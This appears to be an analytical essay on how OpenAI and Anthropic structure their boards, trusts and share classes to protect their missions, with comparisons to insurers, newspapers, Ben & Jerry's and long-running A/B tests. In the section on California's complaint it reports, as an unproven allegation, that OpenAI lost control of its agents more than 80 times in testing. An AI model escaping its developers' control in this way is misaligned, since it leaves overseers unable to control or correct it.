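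Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation presents its work as programmes that include curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. These may do a lot of good, but a foundation doesn't need to control an AI company to fund medical research. The attorneys general left the Foundation in control so that it would do more than give money away.

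OpenAI has responded to concerns about oversight partly by bringing in outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four organisations, including the independent evaluator METR, would examine the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Embedded assessors could tell the committee things that part-time directors would not discover themselves, but the committee or the company would still decide whether to stop a release.

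### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation had to decide whether the company's board had neglected safety, most of those voting would be judging their own conduct. The agreements address this with annual training on the duties of each role.

The agreements also required the Foundation to appoint at least one director besides Kolter who didn't sit on the company's board. On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the restructuring's first year, calls this a last-minute appointment that met only the bare minimum. "Last-minute" is a little harsh, since the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, but two directors can't outvote nine. Christiano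 can ask awkward questions and put objections on record, which might matter if a court or an attorney general later examined a decision.

The Foundation's wealth creates another conflict of interest, which more independent directors wouldn't remove. Its stake in the company is worth nearly $200 billion. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion, twice what it said in March it would spend over the following year. A director who cared only about charity could therefore have a legitimate reason to oppose the delay. The nonprofit gets more to spend as the company grows, which OpenAI presented as an advantage of the restructuring, but this also gives the body meant to restrain the company a strong interest in its growth.

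Several directors also have their own business interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman holds more than $2 billion in stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and Taylor runs a company that partners with it. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant customers. Some of these interests can conflict with those of OpenAI's shareholders as well as with its mission. For example, a director with a stake in a supplier might want OpenAI to pay that supplier more.

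OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June 2026 for selling shares to the public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Critics want it to confirm that the Class N shares and the committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a sale. The Foundation could refuse to approve changes that weakened its rights, but nine of its 11 directors would also sit on the board proposing the sale.

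### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic gave its decisive shares to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The LTBT is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows to exist for a purpose instead of for named beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the design as Anthropic's lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

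The trust holds Anthropic's only Class T share, which has no economic rights. At first the trust could elect one of the board's five directors, and that number grew in stages. It can now elect four of seven, and can also remove the directors it elects.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it expected the trustees to concentrate on rare, extreme decisions. For example, they might make sure that the company's leaders had a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

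Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says that Anthropic's trust can block important decisions. Anthropic itself says only that it must warn the trustees before taking certain major steps, which gives them time to act through their directors. This works only if the directors agree with the trustees or the trustees are prepared to replace them.

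The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, though the company may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' secrets. If the trustees neglected their purpose, Anthropic or large, long-standing groups of its shareholders could take them to court, but the people meant to benefit from the mission could not.

The trust has been slow to use its power to elect a majority of the board. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026 and that his seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders, with the chief executive able to break ties. The trust therefore lacked a working majority for at least four months while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, though it could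 have restored that majority with one appointment. A careful search for a good director may explain the delay, and there is no public sign that a vote split between the two groups of directors.

Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, was still there in October 2026. The other trustees at that time were Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and the fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz regards this as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees mainly choose directors, which calls for judgement about people more than technical skill. But those directors will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and trustees who can't assess that decision will struggle to tell whether they chose well.

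### The founders' share

The trust elects four directors, and Anthropic's seven co-founders largely decide who fills the other three seats because they control a new share. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds this single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The share has no economic rights, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock.

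| Class | Who holds it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, together worth 49.9% of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
| F | The founders' company | 50.1% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Economic rights but almost no votes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors |

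A majority of Anthropic's seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four can outvote every other shareholder. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share lapses once fewer than three founders have been with the company for 90 days. Public shareholders would then elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose. KSL reports that directors would also move to staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder to replace the whole board at once.

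Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes this phrase and a warning from the prospectus that the company's decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests. Ordinary shareholders can't vote the founders out for delaying a model or refusing a contract. They can still sell their shares, but that matters less to a company with more than $100 billion in hand.

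But the arrangement protects whatever the founders want, so it does not restrain them if they change their minds. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* notes that they had never held extra votes before. Founder control is also common at companies with no special mission. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which usually lets founders keep most of the votes.

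Each founder also has a financial stake of about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

Nasdaq's rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the board's nominations and corporate governance committee. But both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, are directors chosen by the trust.

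### Who can overrule the trust?

In 2023, Anthropic's rules allowed three ways to amend the trust. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the right to elect most of them. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this third route a failsafe for an experiment it might have got wrong, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power.

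*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the failsafe might let shareholders overrule the trustees whenever it mattered. Outsiders couldn't settle the question because Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement. loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that would let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, as was a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can choose.

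The share sale made it somewhat clearer whether a trust can hold the company to its mission. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Investors who want higher profits therefore can't remove this safeguard by themselves. The risk now comes from the founders and employees, who own stock, though many also joined because of the mission.

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision even though they had no vote on it. Anthropic has given its staff a formal say in a conflict that they could probably decide anyway by threatening to leave. That say may even strengthen the trust, because the founders can't use this route without employees' support. But it would help little if nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive, as they did at OpenAI.

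Changing Anthropic's basic purpose should be harder. Under Delaware law, directors must normally approve a change to the certificate of incorporation before shareholders vote on it. The trust elects most of the directors and the founders hold most of the votes, so neither could ordinarily make the change without the other.

### Three structures and few tests

Google DeepMind makes a useful comparison because its parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation.

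| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' share normally decides the rest | Alphabet's shareholders, with its two founders holding just over half the votes |
| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission with returns and the interests of people affected | No special duty |
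| Who can weaken the safeguards | The Foundation, after notifying the attorneys general of major changes | The founders and employees together, or the trustees with others' agreement | Alphabet |
| Known tests | The 2023 dismissal and two requests for delays | No public conflict between the trust and managers | Google ended talks about greater independence |

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the same three companies and concludes that they all resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests, whatever their structure. The financial pressure Lévesque describes is real, but the conclusion goes too far. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at considerable risk to its sales, and OpenAI's committee has held up releases.

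There is no public case in which one of these structures made a company accept a large loss that its managers wanted to avoid. Anthropic's managers made its biggest sacrifices themselves, and OpenAI's managers didn't resist the delays. The structures may still have influenced those decisions, because managers who know that a trust or committee is watching may act before being told to. Outsiders could not tell whether managers acted for that reason or because they had good intentions.

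### Musk's lawsuit

Outsiders can sometimes use the courts when the people inside a company won't act. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of its main early donors, sued it, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found against him because he had brought his claims too late, so it didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose.

Time limits on lawsuits can make it hard to sue over mission drift, because drift happens gradually. A donor who sues at the first change of direction may have too little evidence, while one who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline. Musk was also an unusual plaintiff. Few donors could have afforded to take the case as far, and his ownership of a competing AI company gave OpenAI's lawyers an easy way to question his motives.

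The lawsuit failed, but it was still useful to the public because it forced OpenAI to disclose information that its governance documents had allowed it to keep private. At the trial, Kolter described the SSC's requests for delays, and Taylor explained how he saw the Foundation's role. The case also revealed details of Altman's outside investments. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, ten state attorneys general and a US House committee have since taken up the question of his business dealings.

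### California's complaint

State attorneys general can sue without owning shares or having made a donation. In November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about how carefully they tested them. It blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

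California brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither law depends on the restructuring agreements, which don't appear in the complaint's opening paragraphs. The state could have brought much the same case against a company with no mission.

General laws have practical advantages. To show that OpenAI's directors had broken their promise to consider only the mission, the state would need evidence of what they were thinking when they made each decision. Under a general law, the state can compare what OpenAI said about its safeguards with what it did, and argue that the company misled the public. If the state wins, a court could also order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whatever its directors believe the mission requires.

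The agreements were supposed to keep the attorney general informed about the company through regular meetings with its leaders. But according to the complaint, the state had to issue subpoenas when it investigated the incidents, and OpenAI answered them mostly with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If this is accurate, then barely a year after signing the agreements, the official with the clearest authority to enforce them was struggling to find out what had happened.

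## Which safeguards have protected missions outside the AI industry?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's current arrangements are recent, but insurers, newspapers and an ice cream company have operated under similar ones for decades. The strongest evidence comes from US health insurers that gave up nonprofit status, because researchers could compare their prices with those in places where insurers had not converted.

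### Insurers that gave up nonprofit status

In the 1930s and 1940s, US states exempted Blue Cross and Blue Shield health plans from taxes and some insurance rules. In return, the plans were supposed to cover people whom other insurers turned away. From the 1990s, plans in 16 states became for-profit companies. Supporters said converting would help the plans raise capital and merge with plans in other states.

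*Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (Dafny, 2019) studied insurers' conversions to for-profit status in 11 states, using data on employers' health insurance from 1997 to 2009. Across all 28 local markets, conversion had no significant effect on average premiums. But where the converting plan had a large share of the market, both the plan and its rivals raised prices. An earlier draft, quoted by The Incidental Economist, put the rise at about 13% where the plan had held more than a fifth of the market, and at roughly zero elsewhere. These figures are for policies under which the insurer, rather than the employer, pays claims.

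A small insurer that raises its prices loses customers to its rivals, so its legal form makes little difference to what it can charge. A large insurer can charge more without losing many customers, but a large nonprofit may choose not to because it wants to cover as many people as possible. Its low price also limits what its rivals can charge. This suggests that nonprofit control of an AI lab would matter most if the lab pulled well ahead of its competitors.

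The increases took time to appear. Figures in Dafny's appendix imply that, where the converting plan had a large market share, premiums were about 2% higher in the year of conversion, 6% higher a year later and 13% higher from the third year on. A check after one year would have caught less than half of the eventual rise. Dafny also estimates plan quality from employees' choices between plans, and finds no sign that customers got better insurance for the extra money.

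Insurers choose when to convert, so prices might have risen anyway. But Dafny found that, before the conversions, premiums had followed a similar path in these markets and in markets where a plan tried to convert and failed. On average, premiums rose after conversions by plans that had already become mutual companies, which belong to their policyholders, but not after plans went straight from nonprofit to for-profit. This comparison rests on few separate decisions in only 11 states, but it leaves some doubt about how much nonprofit status itself had held prices down.

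Conversion also seems to have changed whom the plans served. Lieber (2017), in *Does Health Insurance Coverage Fall when Nonprofit Insurers Become For-Profits?*, found that five years after a conversion, it had raised the share of people with health insurance by 1.4 percentage points. States where regulators had blocked a conversion saw no similar gain. But coverage rose only among people in good health and without disabilities, and only where insurers could charge sicker customers more. The converted plans may have helped to insure more people while doing less for those they had received tax breaks to cover, so total enrolment alone could have made the conversions look successful.

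Regulators often treated a nonprofit health plan's assets as public property, even when they let the plan become a for-profit company. Blue Cross of California had to give all $3.2 billion of its assets to two new health foundations. Other states refused conversions because they disagreed with the plan about its assets, or because executives stood to receive large payments. Treating the assets as public property kept money in charitable use, but it did not require the new company to keep insuring people who were ill.

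### Companies owned by foundations

A foundation can own a company that has been for-profit from the start. Bosch and Rolex both have foundation owners, and the arrangement is common in Denmark. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned Danish firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others.

| | Foundation-owned firms | Other firms |
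|---|---|---|
| Firms that closed or merged | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Share of assets financed by owners' capital | 52% | 42% |
| Score for long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |

The last row makes the comparison difficult, because large firms tend to survive longer whoever owns them. The differences remained when the researchers compared only large firms. But the difference in closures was no longer statistically significant when the comparison was with family firms, so a committed family may protect a company from closure about as well as a foundation does.

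A company's survival is also weak evidence that it has kept a social mission. Many Danish foundations exist mainly to preserve the company they own, and Thomsen and colleagues left out foundations that put charity ahead of business. Their results show that a foundation can keep a company going and its ownership stable, but not whether the company still does what its founder wanted.

The evidence on foundation-owned firms' profits is mildly encouraging. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that they performed slightly better than other firms among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992. A later review, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), concludes that the model is financially sustainable but depends on good governance that "cannot be taken for granted". Governance matters because a foundation has no shareholders of its own to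 replace a complacent board.

An early version of *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* comes closer to measuring social purpose by comparing the environmental and social ratings of listed companies in 28 countries. Foundation-owned companies scored higher than similar family firms, but the comparison with similar firms owned by ordinary investors showed only that they scored no worse. If foundation ownership gave companies a stronger sense of public purpose, one would expect them to score higher than both groups. The ratings are also only proxies for social purpose, and they favour large companies with staff to write reports.

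Foundations are also reluctant to dilute their ownership, so the companies they own must rely heavily on retained profits. This suits a brewer better than an AI lab, which needs more outside capital. OpenAI's nonprofit is an unusual foundation owner because it kept control while giving up most of the economic stake.

### The Guardian and the New York Times

The Guardian's owner, John Scott, gave up his family's financial interest in 1936 and placed the newspaper in a trust. His father and brother had died within months of each other, and another death could have brought a tax bill large enough to force a sale. The Scott Trust became a limited company in 2008, but its rules forbid dividends. Its central purpose is to keep the Guardian financially and editorially independent permanently.

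The trust's money has probably mattered as much as its rules. In 2014 the Guardian's parent company greatly enlarged its endowment by selling its stake in Auto Trader, a car sales business, for more than £600 million. The parent company made an operating loss of about £69 million in 2015–16. It cut jobs and asked readers for voluntary contributions, and three years later it roughly broke even without putting the news behind a paywall. An owner without such reserves might have had to charge readers or sell the paper.

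The trust protects only what its purpose covers. In December 2024 it agreed to sell the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, to Tortoise Media, although journalists at both papers went on strike against the deal. The trustees could argue that the sale helped the Guardian, the paper the trust exists to protect.

The New York Times Company sells shares to the public, but the Ochs-Sulzberger family keeps control. The company's Class B shares make up less than 1% of the stock and elect about 70% of the directors. A family trust holds nearly all the Class B shares, and its main aim is to keep the paper independent.

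Outside investors challenged this arrangement in 2007. Morgan Stanley's fund managers wanted the company to end its two classes of shares, and holders of about 42% of the ordinary shares withheld their votes from the directors. The family kept control, and Morgan Stanley sold its stake. Keeping control became expensive in 2009, when the company suspended its dividend, which many family members had relied on, and borrowed $250 million at 14% interest from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim.

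The Bancroft family had similar power over Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal. Also in 2007, Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation offered about 65% more than the market price for the company's shares. The family resisted at first, then split, and enough members agreed to sell. At both companies, special voting shares kept outsiders from forcing a sale but could not prevent one that the holders of those shares wanted.

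Founder control doesn't have to cost other shareholders money. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that went public with several classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But strong companies may find it easier to insist on founder control, so the share structure may not have caused the better returns.

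### The board that Unilever agreed to leave alone

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that it did not fully control. The ice cream maker had campaigned on social issues for years, and its founders wanted that to continue. The board would look after the social mission while Unilever ran the business. According to Fortune (2022), Ben & Jerry's said the contract also gave the board authority to protect the brand's reputation and integrity.

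The arrangement lasted about two decades without a public break. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded the next year by selling the brand's rights in Israel to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, who could carry on selling there. Ben & Jerry's sued to block the deal, a judge refused an emergency order, and the two sides reached a settlement that left the sale in place.

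In 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of censoring its statements on Gaza. It later accused Unilever of suppressing criticism of President Trump and removing a chief executive who supported the brand's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which became Ben & Jerry's new parent. A new nine-year limit on directors' terms, which counted years already served, disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The parent had also stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry's Foundation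 wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum* (McQuiston, 2026). The court ruling only let the foundation join the lawsuit.

On 21 August 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that he did so mainly because he read the merger agreement as giving neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors' challenge to the new eligibility rules and the claims over missed payments could go ahead.

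Five days later the company named three new directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Ben Cohen, a co-founder, said the appointments were improper (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, 2026). A company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. Magnum has also accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation. If true, the accusation would have given Magnum a good reason to want a new chair, but it would not explain why two other directors also had to leave.

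Ben & Jerry's parent company has so far prevailed on almost everything that matters to the mission. The contract gave the Ben & Jerry's board responsibilities but, as the judge read it, no clear way to sue the parent for ignoring them. The parent also controlled the money and found a way to change who could sit on the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is in a stronger position because it elects most of Anthropic's directors. But anyone designing such a body could still learn from Ben & Jerry's to check who can sue, who controls the money and who decides which members are eligible.

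Two decades of cooperation also had some value, since many buyers absorb a small company's culture much faster. The board existed for situations in which its parent company strongly opposed its position, but it lost its power when that happened.

### Benefit corporations and their reports

There is little evidence on whether public benefit corporation status changes how directors behave. Most studies look instead at what the companies write and whether they report. Companies also choose the status, so those with it may have been more public-spirited to begin with.

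Many US states require benefit corporations to publish regular reports on their social performance, but in 2015 the legal scholar J. Haskell Murray reported that fewer than one in ten of the early benefit corporations he checked had complied. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon later examined the purposes that prominent public benefit corporations had put in their charters, and found most too vague to have much legal force or to reliably constrain the companies.

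Investors have been fairly relaxed about public benefit corporation status. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon found that venture capital funds had put roughly $2.5 billion into these companies by 2019. That may mean a social purpose and good returns can go together, but it may also mean investors don't expect the status to cost them anything.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, gave up its B Corp certification after pressure from investors. The nonprofit B Lab awards this certification to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. To stay certified, Etsy also had to become a legal benefit corporation. It sold shares to the public in 2015 and had not converted by May 2017, when a hedge fund with about 2% of the stock attacked its high costs. The board replaced the chief executive, and within two months the company had announced that it would cut more than a fifth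 of its jobs. That November, Etsy said it would let the certification lapse because converting was too complicated for a company that was already publicly traded.

The investors had mainly complained about costs and growth, and there is no public sign that they demanded an end to the certification. Etsy's priorities had changed before it lost the certification. In 2018 it raised its commission on sales from 3.5% to 5% and said it would spend most of the extra money on attracting buyers. Sellers could benefit from that, so the higher fee is weak evidence that Etsy drifted from its mission. But the certification did nothing to slow the change in priorities, because Etsy could decline to renew it.

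Legal public benefit corporation status is somewhat harder to drop. In Delaware, the directors and the holders of a majority of the voting shares must approve the change. Delaware lowered the shareholder threshold from two-thirds in 2020.

### How Google learned to show fewer ads

All these arrangements concern who makes decisions, but a well-meaning board can still miss a harm that builds up slowly. Google faced this problem with ads in its search results. An ordinary A/B test might run for a week or two and show that more ads bring more clicks. But if the extra ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore ads altogether.

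*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether the ads users see affect how often they click later. Google showed some users a different set of ads for months, then showed them the same ads as everyone else. Because both groups now saw identical pages, any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

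Waiting until the end to see a result was inconvenient, so the researchers added a third group. Each day they picked a new random set of users who normally saw the standard ads, and showed them the heavier advertising for that day only. They could then see the learning as it happened by comparing that day's group with people who had seen heavier advertising for months.

People's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off. A simple version of the pattern is

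C(t) = (1 + s) × (1 − L × (1 − e^−kt)),

where C(t) is the number of clicks after t days compared with the standard page, s is the immediate gain from more ads, L is the eventual fall in willingness to click, and k is how fast people learn.

Suppose showing more ads immediately brings 6% more clicks, but eventually makes people 8% less willing to click, with half of that decline happening within 60 days. After two weeks, clicks are still up by 4.7%, so an ordinary test would favour the extra ads. The gain disappears after about three and a half months, and clicks end up 2.5% below where they started.

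In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this cut was good for both users and the business.

Google's long-run interests matched its users' interests here, because annoyed people stopped clicking. But a company that also sells an ad-free version can earn some money by annoying its users. In 2018 Jason Huang and colleagues reported a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which more audio ads made people listen less but also pushed some of them to pay for a version without ads.

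Facebook kept a random group of users free of ads for years. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much users would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a while. Across 53,083 people, it found no significant difference in that amount between those who saw ads and those who did not. A company that looked only at this result would have no reason to show fewer ads. But people can value a service highly even when it makes them worse off, so the result doesn't settle whether the ads were harmless.

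### Testing a tutor against its purpose

A charity with an AI tutor could use the same design to measure learning instead of clicks. At the start of a school year, it would randomly choose some pupils to keep the current version while everyone else received each update. At the end of the year, both groups would use the same version for a few weeks and then take a mathematics test without AI. A difference in their scores would show how the year's updates had affected their learning, even if every update had looked harmless when staff approved it.

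For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, the group that kept the old version would need about (2.8/d)² pupils, as long as the other group is much larger. Detecting a difference of 0.05, slightly less than the gain in the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy, would take only about 3,100 pupils. The charity would need more if it assigned versions by school rather than by pupil. It would also have to test pupils who had stopped using the tutor, since those it had not helped might be the first to leave.

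A group like Google's third one could help the charity detect whether pupils are becoming dependent on the tutor. The charity could give the updated tutor to a few pupils for one day and compare them with pupils who had used it for months. If the long-term users gave up sooner when working alone, the tutor would probably be weakening the skill it was supposed to build.

Running two versions for a year costs money. It would also be wrong to withhold an urgent safety fix from one group, but staff could apply such fixes to both versions and still compare everything else. A general chatbot is harder to test because no single test covers all its uses. Its developer could start with narrower questions, such as whether people who ask for help with writing can still write well without the chatbot.

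The larger difficulty is that managers may not act on an unwelcome result. Google's managers had a financial reason to act on their result. If the updated tutor taught less but sold better, the charity's managers would have a reason to stop the study or choose another measure. The trustees would therefore need to set the measure in advance and receive the result directly. An AI lab could give that role to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

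### The safeguards compared

The table also includes fixed-term public charters such as the BBC's, and the hiring and regular staff meetings that helped some small social enterprises.

| Safeguard | What it can block | Who can undo it | What it costs | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit status | Payouts to owners, and perhaps higher prices where rivals are weak | The board, usually with regulators' consent | Harder to raise capital | Good on prices, thinner on wider aims |
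| Foundation ownership | Takeovers and demands for dividends | The foundation's board, within its charter | Less outside capital, and a board few can remove | Large comparisons on survival, little on mission |
| Family or founder shares | Pressure from other shareholders | The family or founders | Other shareholders lose most of their say | A few contrasting cases |
| Independent mission board | Interference by a parent that respects the contract | A parent that controls money or eligibility | Disputes and legal fees | One well-documented case, mostly a failure |
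| Public benefit corporation status | Some lawsuits for putting purpose ahead of profit | Directors and a majority of voting shares in Delaware | Little | Weak on reporting, very little on behaviour |
| Fixed-term public charter | Quiet changes of purpose | The government | Repeated political bargaining | Mostly the history of single broadcasters |
| Hiring and regular staff meetings | One aim crowding out the other in daily work | Managers | Staff time and slower decisions | Small comparisons of enterprises |
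| Long-running control groups | Gradual harm that short tests miss | Managers, unless the board controls the study | Running two versions for months | Randomised trials of the method, none of it as a protection for a mission |
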